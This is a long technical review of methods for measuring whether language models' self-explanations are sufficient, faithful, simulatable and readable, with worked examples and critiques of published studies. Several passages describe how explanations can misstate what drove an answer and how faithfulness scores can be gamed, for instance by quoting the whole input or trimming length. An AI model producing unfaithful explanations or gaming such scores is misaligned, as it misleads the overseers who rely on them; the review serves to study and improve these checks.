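$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r),$$

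where $x \setminus r$ is the input without those words.

Suppose a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 given the whole refund question, 0.85 given only the statement that Ana came back within thirty days, and 0.30 given everything except that statement. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Both results are good, because the sufficiency score should be low and the comprehensiveness score high.

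The reason in explanation A did so well here even though it is not logically sufficient. The student may have learned that people who ask about refunds usually have their receipts, and the score of 0.05 measures only how it responds to one shortened question.

An explanation that quotes the entire input gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero, and removing it leaves nothing behind, so a fair comparison has to limit how much an explanation may quote. Comprehensiveness scores can also be too low. The loan student from the previous section approves anyone who has never defaulted and has a high income or a guarantor. If an applicant has both and the explanation cites only her income, removing the income changes nothing because the student still approves her for having a guarantor. The comprehensiveness score is therefore zero, even though income is part of the student's rule.

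A more basic problem is that a text with most of its words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that this undermines both explanations that depend on such inputs and the scores that evaluate them. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, part of the fall may be due to the strangeness of the text. One check is to remove the same number of words at random. If that lowered the probability to 0.50, as much as 0.40 of the 0.60 fall might have nothing to do with the stated reasons.

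In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues also treat this shift as a major concern, and they examine retraining the model on the altered inputs instead. The retrained model has seen shortened texts in training, but the score then describes that model, which may rely on different words than the student people use.

Prose explanations paraphrase the input, so there may be no exact words to keep or remove. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) handles this by testing named features. In one of its tasks, a language model recommends an advisor for a client described by 18 features and ranks the three features that mattered most. To score a feature, the researchers keep it, replace the other 17 with the word "unknown", and run the model three times. The sufficiency score is the share of valid responses that name the original advisor, so two matches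 in three valid responses give 0.67. The researchers then compute the rank correlation between these scores and the model's ranking. With three features and no ties, that correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a single explanation gives very little information and only averages over many explanations are useful.

These researchers kept the list of candidate advisors fixed, and they state that their score measures sufficiency relative to that context. The refund example similarly required holding the shop's rule constant while varying the facts of the case. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak use "sufficiency" in yet another sense, to mean how well an explanation justifies the correct answer. An explanation could meet that standard without showing why the model chose its own answer.

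### Letting the model imagine the other inputs

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, designed a sufficiency test for free prose that needs no truncated texts. Instead of cutting the original input, they consider other complete inputs that could have received the same explanation. The explanation $e$ is sufficient if the model responds to those inputs, on average, as it did to the original:

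$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x')\, p(x' \mid e)\, dx'.$$

The last factor, $p(x' \mid e)$, is the probability of each alternative input $x'$ given the explanation, and someone has to choose this distribution. Nguyen and her co-authors prove that unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution and insufficient under another. For example, the reliability of the bank's explanation "she has never defaulted" depended on who was applying.

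Nguyen and colleagues solve this by letting the model choose the alternative inputs. The model first answers the question and then explains its answer. The researchers then prompt it to write alternative inputs that fit its explanation. The model answers these as well, and the researchers compare the new outputs with the original one, using an information-theoretic measure they call self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff).

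Suppose that a student answers Ana's question with a probability of 0.95 for "yes" and explains that she came back well within the thirty days. When asked for other cases that fit this explanation, it writes ten. In eight, the customer has a receipt, and the student again gives "yes" 0.95. In the other two, she has lost it, and "yes" gets 0.05. The average is 0.77, well short of 0.95, because the explanation left out whether the customer has a receipt, which varies across the student's own cases and changes its answer. If the student had written ten cases in which the customer had a receipt, the same explanation would have passed.

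The method fills two gaps in earlier tests. Some tests add a hint to a question and check whether the explanation mentions it. For example, a tester might ask whether 3! equals 3 or 6 and suggest 3. These tests can detect only influences that the tester thought of in advance. Other tests compare how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation, but they don't examine what the explanation claims.

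In the experiments, explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models were judged by their own assumptions, which should favour them. SCSuff agreed with the planted-hint tests where those applied, and it correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy and output uncertainty. *Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier version of the paper, reported no correlation with any of these and concluded that making models larger or more accurate would not be enough to improve the score. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the last token, so a developer might be able to flag the worst explanations without running the full procedure.

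A student could still score well by writing only near-copies of the original question, because its outputs would then hardly change, whatever the explanation leaves out. Small students may be prone to this, since writing varied and realistic alternatives is hard. An explanation that states the answer also has an unfair advantage, because the student can invent cases that fit that answer. And a pass means only that the student's own assumptions fill the gaps in the explanation, and a reader may not share them.

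### Predicting what the model will answer

Simulatability measures how much better an observer, usually another model, predicts the student's answer with the explanation than without it. But many explanations reveal the answer. If one ends "so the shop owes her a refund", the observer can copy the answer without learning anything about the reasons for it.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction, known as LAS. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. The researchers divide the explanations into those that leak and those that do not, compute the average improvement within each group, and take the plain average of the two:

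$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 explanations, 90 simply state the answer and 10 say something irrelevant. Without explanations, the observer is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups. With them, it is right in all 90 leaking cases and still in only 6 of the other 10, so overall accuracy rises from 60 to 96 per cent, a raw gain of 36 points. LAS averages the two groups' gains, 40 points and zero, to give 20. The correction therefore removes less than half of a gain that came entirely from leakage.

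LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, however small one of them is. In this example, a single non-leaking explanation can move LAS by 5 points, while a leaking one can move it by about half a point. Such imbalance is common. Among the human-written explanations that the LAS researchers measured, about 85 per cent leaked on CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats an objection it credits to Danish Pruthi and colleagues, that heavy leakage can make the averaging ineffective.

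The LAS paper does not treat leakage as a fault in itself. This is reasonable, because an explanation that states the rule and every relevant fact also lets the observer work out the answer without the question, as explanation B does in the refund example. LAS puts such an explanation in the same group as one that only says "because the answer is yes".

Pruthi and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem by giving the observer explanations only during training. The observer, a second model, learns to imitate the first with the help of the first model's explanations, then predicts the first model's answers on new inputs without any explanations to copy from. If it agrees with the first model on 80 per cent of new cases after ordinary training and on 86 per cent after training with explanations, the explanations score 6 points. The procedure closely resembles distillation. However, explanations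 can help a learner for reasons unrelated to how the first model decided, for instance by pointing out which part of a long document is relevant to the task.

Another way to prevent copying is to ask for predictions about a different question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does this with a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain, on the principle that a faithful explanation should reveal a model's criteria and so help an observer predict its behaviour on related inputs. The student that wrote explanation C would score badly because it approves every question that contains the word "receipt". An observer who read that Ana brought the kettle back after 19 days would expect the student to refuse a return after 80 days, but it would approve the return if the question contained that word.

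The researchers evaluated 18 of the strongest proprietary and open models of the time and concluded that self-explanations are imperfect but help predict a model's behaviour. In the conference summary, they add that tests that rely on biasing a model work poorly on strong models, which are harder to bias. These findings are weaker evidence about small student models, which may be easier to bias and worse at describing their own criteria.

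### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Intervention tests come closest to measuring faithfulness because they change the input and show what affects the answer. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the basic version, the Counterfactual Test, in 2023. A program inserts a word into the question and runs the model again. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation fails.

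*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. In the first, a teacher is warning her pupils to be quiet in a museum, and the model is asked whether it follows that she wants them to enjoy the trip. It answers that the text does not settle this. When the program changes "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model switches its answer to "contradiction", and its explanation passes because it uses the new word. In the second, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model answers that the text does not settle whether he is outdoors. When the program adds "greyish" to describe the building, the model answers that he is outdoors, and its explanation fails because it refers only to the sweeping.

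A student can pass this test every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and the same three co-authors had therefore proposed a Correlational Counterfactual Test in 2024. It measures the correlation between whether the explanation mentions the inserted word and how far the word shifted the model's probabilities. An explanation that repeats everything mentions harmless words as often as influential ones, so there is no correlation. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. In the greyish case, the probability of "follows" rose from 0.2 to 93.8 per cent and that of "uncertain" fell from 99.8 to 6.1, so the shift is (93.6 + 93.7)/2, or about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

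In the 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues simplify the correlational test by recording only whether the answer changed. This version, the phi-CCT, needs no token probabilities, which companies often withhold. It accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the original correlational scores, compared with 9 per cent for the plain Counterfactual Test. They also prove that if the words a model mentions in its explanations are statistically independent of those words' influence on its answers, its expected correlation is zero, given enough data, but it can still get a perfect score on the plain test.

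#### How verbosity affects the score

The correlational tests have a weakness of their own, which Siegel and colleagues bring out by treating the explanation as a detector of influential words. Let TPR be the share of influential insertions that explanations mention and FPR the share of harmless insertions that they mention. If $k$ is the number of influential insertions divided by the number of harmless ones, then

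$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(\text{TPR}\cdot k + \text{FPR})\,\big((1-\text{TPR})\,k + 1 - \text{FPR}\big)}}.$$

Longer explanations mention more influential words and more harmless ones. For example, a concise style might mention 50 per cent of the influential words and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, while a verbose style might mention 90 per cent and 50 per cent. The formula then gives the scores below.

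| | Concise | Verbose |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Test | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| phi-CCT, if half of the insertions change the answer | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| phi-CCT, if 1.4 per cent change the answer | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Area under the curve, from this style alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The plain test favours verbose explanations. The phi-CCT gives verbose and concise styles equal scores when influential words are common, and favours the concise style when they are rare, as they usually are. On ComVE, a dataset that tests whether a model can spot which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed the answer of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the researchers told that model to be concise, its correlational scores rose, as expected from the formula. A student with a terse teacher might score better for the same reason, without being any better at recognising what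 influenced its answers.

Their remedy is F-AUROC, the area in the last row. They test the model under five conditions, four with length instructions ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and one with no instruction. They plot the pair of rates from each condition as a point and measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. The score runs from 0.5, for mentions unrelated to influence, to 1. A model that could produce both styles in the table would score 0.78, higher than either style alone, because F-AUROC increases when a model can control its level of detail.

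That credit affects comparisons between a teacher and its distilled student. Suppose the teacher can write in both styles, but the student learned only the concise one and ignores instructions about length. The student scores 0.70 and the teacher 0.78, even though their explanations are equally informative at the concise length. Anyone who compares the two should therefore report the separate rates as well as the area.

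#### What an insertion can miss

The program inserts only adjectives and adverbs, one at a time. If the question already contains a reason strong enough to settle the answer, adding a second equally good reason won't change the answer, and the test will count the second reason as having no effect. The test also relies on crude word matching to decide whether an explanation mentions the inserted word. It counts an explanation that calls the word irrelevant but not one that uses a synonym, and it doesn't penalize incoherence. Siegel and colleagues warn that a student trained on these scores could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, or to produce bags of words with no argument connecting them.

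Some of the changes in the answers may have no sensible reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's output and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Siegel's team avoided random variation by always taking the model's most probable token, but this doesn't prevent trivial edits from changing the answer. Perhaps "greyish" changed the answer just as a comma might. The explanation would still be unfaithful because it omits what made the difference, but it would not be leaving out a sensible reason for the change.

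Larger edits reduce this problem. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) edits whole concepts in the question instead of inserting words, then compares the concepts that most affect the answer with those the explanation mentions. The researchers tested this method on three language models and two question-answering datasets. It can also show which kinds of influence a model tends to leave out.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) has the model propose the edit. In its example, a model judges a CV and then rewrites it to reverse the judgement, and a fresh session judges the new version. If the decision changes as intended, the explanation counts as faithful. The paper also tests the words that a model calls important, since the model should be unable to make its judgement once they are removed. Results depended on the model, the type of explanation and the task, so a student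 that passes with one type may fail with another. Siegel and colleagues note that the tests based on important words don't limit how many a model may name, which makes them as easy to exploit as the plain Counterfactual Test.

### Why larger models score higher, and what follows for students

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families in what was, to their knowledge, the broadest study of this kind. The open models formed 34 pairs, each with a pretrained model, which continues text, and a version trained to follow instructions. They ranged from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The other seven models were proprietary and included Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. All 75 are now old and far less capable than the strongest current models.

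The tasks were ComVE, e-SNLI and ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options each. For each dataset, the researchers tested 20,000 insertions, after another model had kept only the most natural-sounding 5 per cent. They ran each model with the explanation before the answer and with it after, because they wanted to know whether an explanation describes the model's decision, not whether the answer depends on the explanation. An explanation written after the answer can also describe the decision.

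Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the faithfulness measures also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC followed it most closely. A distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher, so we would expect its explanations to be less faithful.

How much less is hard to say, because accuracy rises with size in these families, but a distilled student may answer more accurately than other models of its size. Distillation could improve faithfulness if faithfulness depends on competence at the task, but not if it depends on size itself. The study compares models by family, size and instruction training. It does not compare the same small model before and after distillation, which would settle the question.

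The study includes a comparison that resembles distillation. The pretrained models learned to explain from human-written examples in the prompt, and their explanations were about as long as those examples. On ComVE and e-SNLI, the human explanations were shorter than those instruction-trained models write unprompted by examples, and the pretrained models mentioned fewer influential words and fewer harmless ones. On ECQA, the human explanations were longer, and the pretrained models mentioned more of both. Much of the apparent difference in faithfulness therefore came from length. At a given size, the two kinds of model often lay at different points on the same curve relating the two mention rates, whereas larger models had a better curve. If distilled students behave the same way, copying a teacher's style would change how much they mention but not how well they pick out the influential words.

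Siegel and colleagues' explanation for the upward trend is a reason to be cautious about applying it elsewhere. On common-sense tasks, the reasoning that people find plausible is probably also the reasoning that gives the right answer. A competent model that writes what people expect would then often name the true influences on its answer, even without access to its own workings. A student trained on a good teacher's explanations could benefit in the same way, except where it relies on a shortcut that the teacher does not use. The researchers suggest testing models that have an incentive to hide how they decide.

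In Nguyen's results, however, sufficiency was only weakly related to model size. The two findings are compatible because mentioning a word that changed the answer is much easier than giving all the information the answer depends on, and larger models may improve at one but not the other. A rise in a student's F-AUROC therefore does not necessarily mean that its explanations have become more complete.

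### Which property each test measures

None of these tests measures whether an explanation's claims are true or how convincing people find it, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Checking that an explanation supports its answer does not establish faithfulness, because the student model may have reached the answer without using the stated reasons. The table includes the theorem-prover checks from the previous section because only they test logical sufficiency directly.

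| Test | Property it measures | What can improve the score for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch reading ease | Readability, from the length of words and sentences | Cutting sentences up and dropping connecting words |
| ERASER sufficiency | Predictive sufficiency | Quoting more of the input |
| ERASER comprehensiveness | Reliance on the quoted words, one part of faithfulness | Quoting more of the input, or leaving behind an unnatural text |
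| SCSuff | Predictive sufficiency, over inputs the model imagines | Imagining only near-copies of the original |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | Simulatability | Stating the answer |
| Benefit to a second model in training | Simulatability on new inputs | Useful hints unrelated to how the first model decides |
| Normalized Simulatability Gain | Simulatability on related inputs | A choice of related inputs that avoids the model's shortcuts |
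| Counterfactual Test | Faithfulness, for single inserted words | Repeating the question |
| phi-CCT | Faithfulness, for single inserted words | Being terse when few insertions matter |
| F-AUROC | Faithfulness, for single inserted words, across several lengths | Mentioning only adjectives and adverbs |
| Theorem-prover check | Logical sufficiency | A mistranslation into logic that happens to be provable |

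## Studies in which people read and rate the explanations

A Flesch score predicts how easy a text is to read, and the simplest way to check it is to ask readers. In the usual study, people recruited online see a question, a model's answer and an explanation, then rate how much they agree with statements about the explanation on a 1-to-5 (Likert) scale. Some researchers add questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how much work a task took. The answers are direct evidence of readability and plausibility, but much weaker evidence of logic and faithfulness.

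### Four students and 117 readers

Hendriks and colleagues tested whether improving a teacher model's explanations also improves the student's. Their teacher, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, explained the answers to questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. For one version of the training data, the teacher also criticised each explanation and rewrote it. Its criticisms were often exaggerated, and the rewritten explanations were longer.

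The students were T5 models with 220 and 770 million parameters. Some had multitask training, which treats answering and explaining as separate tasks. Others had counterfactual training, which teaches a student to give a wrong answer when given an explanation for it. A third group had both. The table shows how much the other two kinds of training improved on counterfactual training alone, which produced the least accurate students and the explanations rated lowest in quality.

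| Training | Accuracy, 220M (points) | Accuracy, 770M (points) | Rated quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask, original explanations | +12.66 | +6.24 | +0.138 |
| Both, original explanations | +7.93 | +6.54 | +0.109 |
| Both, rewritten explanations | +10.25 | +4.34 | +0.284 |

The quality figures come from 117 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, who each rated 12 explanations, three from each of four student models. They rated plausibility, understandability, completeness, satisfaction (whether they felt they understood the system well enough) and contrastiveness (whether the explanation justified this answer over the others). Quality is the average of these five ratings. A linear regression that also included the explanation's length estimated a baseline of 4.04 out of 5 and the gain from each kind of training. All the gains in the table are statistically significant at the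 usual threshold except the gain of 0.109, which narrowly misses it.

The last two rows differ only in whether the teacher had rewritten its explanations. Rewriting raised quality by 0.175 and lowered the larger student's accuracy by 2.20 points. The smaller student's accuracy rose by 2.32 points, which could be chance. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that long explanations confuse students, especially small ones, but here the larger student lost accuracy. A designer could also choose multitask training alone, which gave the larger student 1.90 points more accuracy than the combination with rewritten explanations but lowered quality by 0.146.

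These differences in quality are small. The biggest gap on any single dimension was in contrastiveness, between the student with counterfactual training alone and the student with rewritten explanations. A randomly chosen rating of the counterfactual-only student is higher than one of the other student about 40 per cent of the time, counting ties as half; 50 per cent would mean no difference. The researchers collected 1,404 sets of ratings but list only 1,114 in their tests of the separate dimensions.

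The students differed significantly only in completeness and contrastiveness. Readers found the explanations from the student trained on rewritten explanations more complete and better at ruling out the other options. Understandability, which is closest to what this report calls readability, did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), and neither did plausibility (p = 0.10). Because the explanations seemed more complete without being significantly harder to understand, this is mild evidence against a conflict between readability and sufficiency. However, the ratings measure readers' impressions of completeness, and nobody checked the explanations themselves.

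Ratings depended more on who the readers were than on how the student was trained. In a second regression, readers in the United States rated the explanations 0.54 lower than readers in the United Kingdom, and women rated them 0.25 lower than men. The US figure is based on only a handful of people. Because each participant rated all four students, these differences do not favour any one student, but they make it risky to compare averages from separate groups of readers.

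The study included only questions that the students had answered correctly, so it does not show whether explanations of wrong answers would alert readers to the error or reassure them. It also did not measure faithfulness. The inventors of counterfactual training were interested in faithfulness and consistency, and a student could improve on both without readers noticing a difference. The low ratings for counterfactual training therefore do not necessarily contradict the inventors' report of better explanations, although Hendriks and colleagues present them as doing so.

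### Right answers after wrong traces

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025; revised 2026) begins with an experiment, without human readers, that tests whether the traces in the training data have to be correct. A program rather than a teacher model wrote the traces, so every step could be checked automatically. Each trace first named the type of question, then quoted the facts needed to answer it.

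In one example, the question is where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University. According to the passage, he worked at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The correct trace gives the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the sentence about the museum. For the incorrect trace, the program substituted a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer. A student model with a billion parameters, trained on incorrect traces, cited his work for a Royal Air Force college in 1959 but still gave the correct answer, "History Museum of Armenia".

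The researchers used CoTemp QA, which has questions like this one about overlapping dates; Microsoft's MARCO, which has real search queries; and Facebook's bAbI, which has simple reasoning puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on answers alone, on correct traces and on incorrect traces.

| Dataset and student | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
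|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces gave better results than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, by between 3 and 8 points, and worse results in the other three, once by 11 points. Training on answers alone was best in three cases. Correct traces therefore don't guarantee better answers, but the results don't support the stronger claim that correctness is irrelevant. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that student models learn the format of a trace and ignore its meaning, which is plausible here because the correct and incorrect traces follow the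 same template.

The contrast between the two kinds of training may also be less clear than it seems. On CoTemp QA, the two small students trained on irrelevant facts still cited the right ones in 57 and 74 per cent of cases. On MARCO, students trained on incorrect traces found the right passage more often than those trained on correct traces (52.5 against 40.6 per cent for Qwen, and 43.9 against 21.4 per cent for Llama). It is unclear how a student would learn to find the right passage from data in which the cited passage is always wrong.

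According to the abstract, correct traces led to correct answers for only 28 per cent of test problems. That figure is a share of all problems, so it would be low whenever correct traces were rare, even if every correct trace led to a right answer. It is more informative to check whether answers are right more often when the trace is correct. On bAbI, students trained on correct traces cited the right facts for 24.7 per cent of questions. Bhambri and colleagues report a right answer with a fully correct trace for 22.6 per cent, so at least 91 per cent of the correct traces came with right answers. But the students answered 94 per cent of all questions correctly, so a correct trace was no sign that the answer was more likely to be right.

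The researchers also ran a chi-square test of whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent in the students trained on incorrect traces. The statistic was 0.34 for Qwen and 2.93 for Llama, both below the critical value of 3.84, and they concluded that the hypothesis of independence "is correct". A non-significant result cannot establish that. If the two were independent, an association at least as strong as Llama's would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the Llama result is weak evidence against independence. A better argument for their view is that the association is small, with a correlation of about 0.06 for Llama if the test used the 950 CoTemp questions. Even then, the result applies to students trained on incorrect traces, and dependence between trace and answer would be more likely in students trained on correct ones.

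A right answer that follows an irrelevant reason is a practical problem for readers. The Hasratyan trace doesn't support the answer, and it probably doesn't describe how the student found it. If the student had cited the museum, its trace would have looked like a good explanation, but it might have been no more closely connected to the answer.

### The traces that trained best and the traces that read best

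In their second experiment, Bhambri and colleagues trained students on four kinds of trace for CoTemp QA and asked people to rate examples of each. The first kind was DeepSeek-R1's traces for questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned these into the second kind, summaries of under 100 words, and the third kind, explanations of the answer. The fourth kind was the rule-generated correct traces from the first experiment. The students were two Llama and two Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

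The R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in all of the four students but Qwen3-8B. The rule-generated traces did worse than all the R1-based ones. The readers were 100 people in the United States, in four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of trace for the same five questions. Readers rated each trace they saw and answered three workload questions at the end.

| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-generated traces |
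|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| It helped me see why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
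| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are presumably averages, because the median of whole-number ratings is always a whole or half number. The R1 traces did worst on every measure. Their interpretability ratings were still slightly above the middle of the scale, and their workload scores were the bigger problem. The rule-generated traces did best on every statement about the reasoning, though they only tied with the summaries on understanding, and they took more effort than the summaries or the explanations.

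*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports identical ratings from the same group of readers, so it does not count as a second study confirming the first. Both papers report that R1 traces and rule-generated traces differed significantly on every dimension. The companion paper also gives test statistics and p-values, which are hard to reconcile with the averages. R1 traces did not differ significantly from explanations in mental demand, despite scores of 4.65 and 2.92. When R1 traces are compared with rule-generated ones, the test statistic for frustration is more extreme than the one for effort, but its p-value is about a hundred times larger, which should not happen with groups of equal size. The direction of the ratings is consistent enough to be believable, but the exact p-values are not reliable.

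The four kinds of trace differ in many ways at once, which makes the apparent trade-off between training value and readability hard to interpret. The R1 traces are long and full of hesitations, with one fact check after another. The rule-generated traces are two sentences long and always use the same template, so by the second example a reader can predict almost every word. Any of these differences could explain the ratings, and different ones could explain the accuracy. The study also used only five fixed examples, and different questions might have produced a different order.

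The questionnaire labels two of its statements "faithfulness". One is about completeness (the reasoning has no major gaps) and the other is about factual correctness (the reasoning agrees with the facts in the passage). A reader can judge both without knowing anything about the model. The statement about why the model reached its conclusion concerns the model's computation, but the readers could not check it. They gave the rule-generated traces 4.86 for this statement. In the first experiment, students often reached the right answer after a wrong trace of this kind, so a correct trace may not be the reason for the answer either.

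Bhambri and colleagues recommend training on whatever trace gives the best accuracy and producing a separate explanation for people. Their companion paper points to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which generate both a trace and a summary for the user. The trace would then not need to be readable. However, someone would have to test whether the summary is faithful to the trace and whether the trace is faithful to the computation.

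### Explanations for readers at different levels

A comparison of four kinds of trace varies too many things at once. Keeping the model and the question fixed and asking for an easier or harder explanation is cleaner. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov, 2024) did this with four open models, which it does not describe as distilled. The models had to classify a text and explain the label in three sentences to a college, high-school, middle-school or sixth-grade student.

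Changing the requested reading level changed the readability scores, though by less than the researchers had asked for, and mostly left accuracy alone except on a dataset of abusive online posts. On that dataset, as the target reader went from college to sixth grade, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 77.6 per cent for one model, from 65.8 to 61.8 for another and from 60.6 to 55.6 for Llama-3 8B, while the fourth model barely changed. The figures for the first two may be unreliable, because the researchers had to discard a large share of outputs that didn't follow the required format. The drop for Llama-3 8B is the study's best hint that simpler explanations can reduce accuracy, but it comes from a single run on one dataset.

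Five annotators with training in computational linguistics or machine learning then rated 200 explanations of hate-speech labels from two of the models. They identified the requested reading level in 23.7 per cent of cases, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four levels. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people prefer roughly high-school complexity. The support for this is thin, since average coherence ratings ranged only from 2.94 to 3.03 on a four-point scale. One model did best when writing for middle-school students and the other when writing for college students. The annotators also hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.04. The researchers attribute this partly to people's differing views of what counts as hate speech.

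In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch on a larger scale. They collected 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" and asked models for explanations suited to readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Participants then guessed the intended level of each explanation. For 400 questions explained by GPT-4, the majority guess was right about half the time, and most explanations seemed to be at high-school level. For 40 questions with explanations that the researchers had picked from websites, the majority guess was right 79 per cent of the time.

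A second study tested whether the explanations were useful to people at each level of education. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the participant and connected it to something they already knew. This is a better test than clarity, since a clear explanation may contain nothing new. GPT-4's explanations were informative about 20 per cent less often, in relative terms, than those from the web. GPT-4's graduate-level explanations were informative to participants with graduate degrees in physics for only 19 per cent of questions.

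These participants read no text from a distilled model, but Joshi and colleagues ran automatic tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table gives average Flesch reading ease, where a higher score means easier text.

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
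| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

The distilled model wrote for young children in almost the same style as for graduates, and its elementary explanations were about as difficult as GPT-4's graduate ones. The 3-billion-parameter Llama adapted well, so small size is not the reason. Distillation from a reasoning model might have reduced this ability, since the training text was not written for readers of different ages, but the comparison lacks the scores needed to test that, those of the same Llama 8B before distillation. Readers would probably notice how little the difficulty of the distilled model's explanations varied, because reading ease correlated with the levels that people perceived in GPT-4's explanations.

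### Whether readers notice what is missing

The examples that Bhambri and colleagues showed their participants suggest that readers don't reliably mark down explanations with missing steps, so ratings may not be a good measure of logic. In one example, the question is where the Danish executive Stine Bosse worked while she was also at the company TDC. The rule-generated trace names the relation as "during" and quotes her jobs at Tryg and Alka, both from 2002 to 2011. It leaves out her dates at TDC, so a reader can't check that the jobs overlapped. It also leaves out her seven other employers, so a reader can't rule out a third correct answer.

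The R1 trace for the same question includes the TDC dates and a check of every other employer against them, which brings it much closer to logical sufficiency. But over the five examples, readers' average ratings for having no major gaps were 3.33 for the R1 traces and 4.72 for the rule-generated traces.

Their judgement is understandable. The passage was on the screen with all the dates, so they could quickly fill the gaps, and a long trace is harder to follow. The ratings measure whether the text and the passage together satisfy a reader, not whether the text alone guarantees the answer. That guarantee matters most when the reader can't consult the source or wouldn't think of the missing condition.

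An average rating can also hide outright errors. A question about the Canadian politician Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau has two correct answers, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. Participants read an explanation that accepts only the first, citing a constitutional rule that isn't in the passage. The group that read it gave an average rating of 4.29 for consistency with the facts across its five examples. Some of them may have noticed the error, but the average doesn't show it.

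The hate-speech study gives another reason for caution. After reading the explanations, Hsu's annotators agreed with the models' labels 78.3 per cent of the time, although the two models' labels matched the dataset's on only about 51 per cent of texts. The explanations may have persuaded the annotators to accept wrong labels. Or the annotators may have disagreed with the dataset on their own judgement, since its original annotators had often disagreed among themselves. A control group that saw the labels without explanations would have distinguished between these possibilities.

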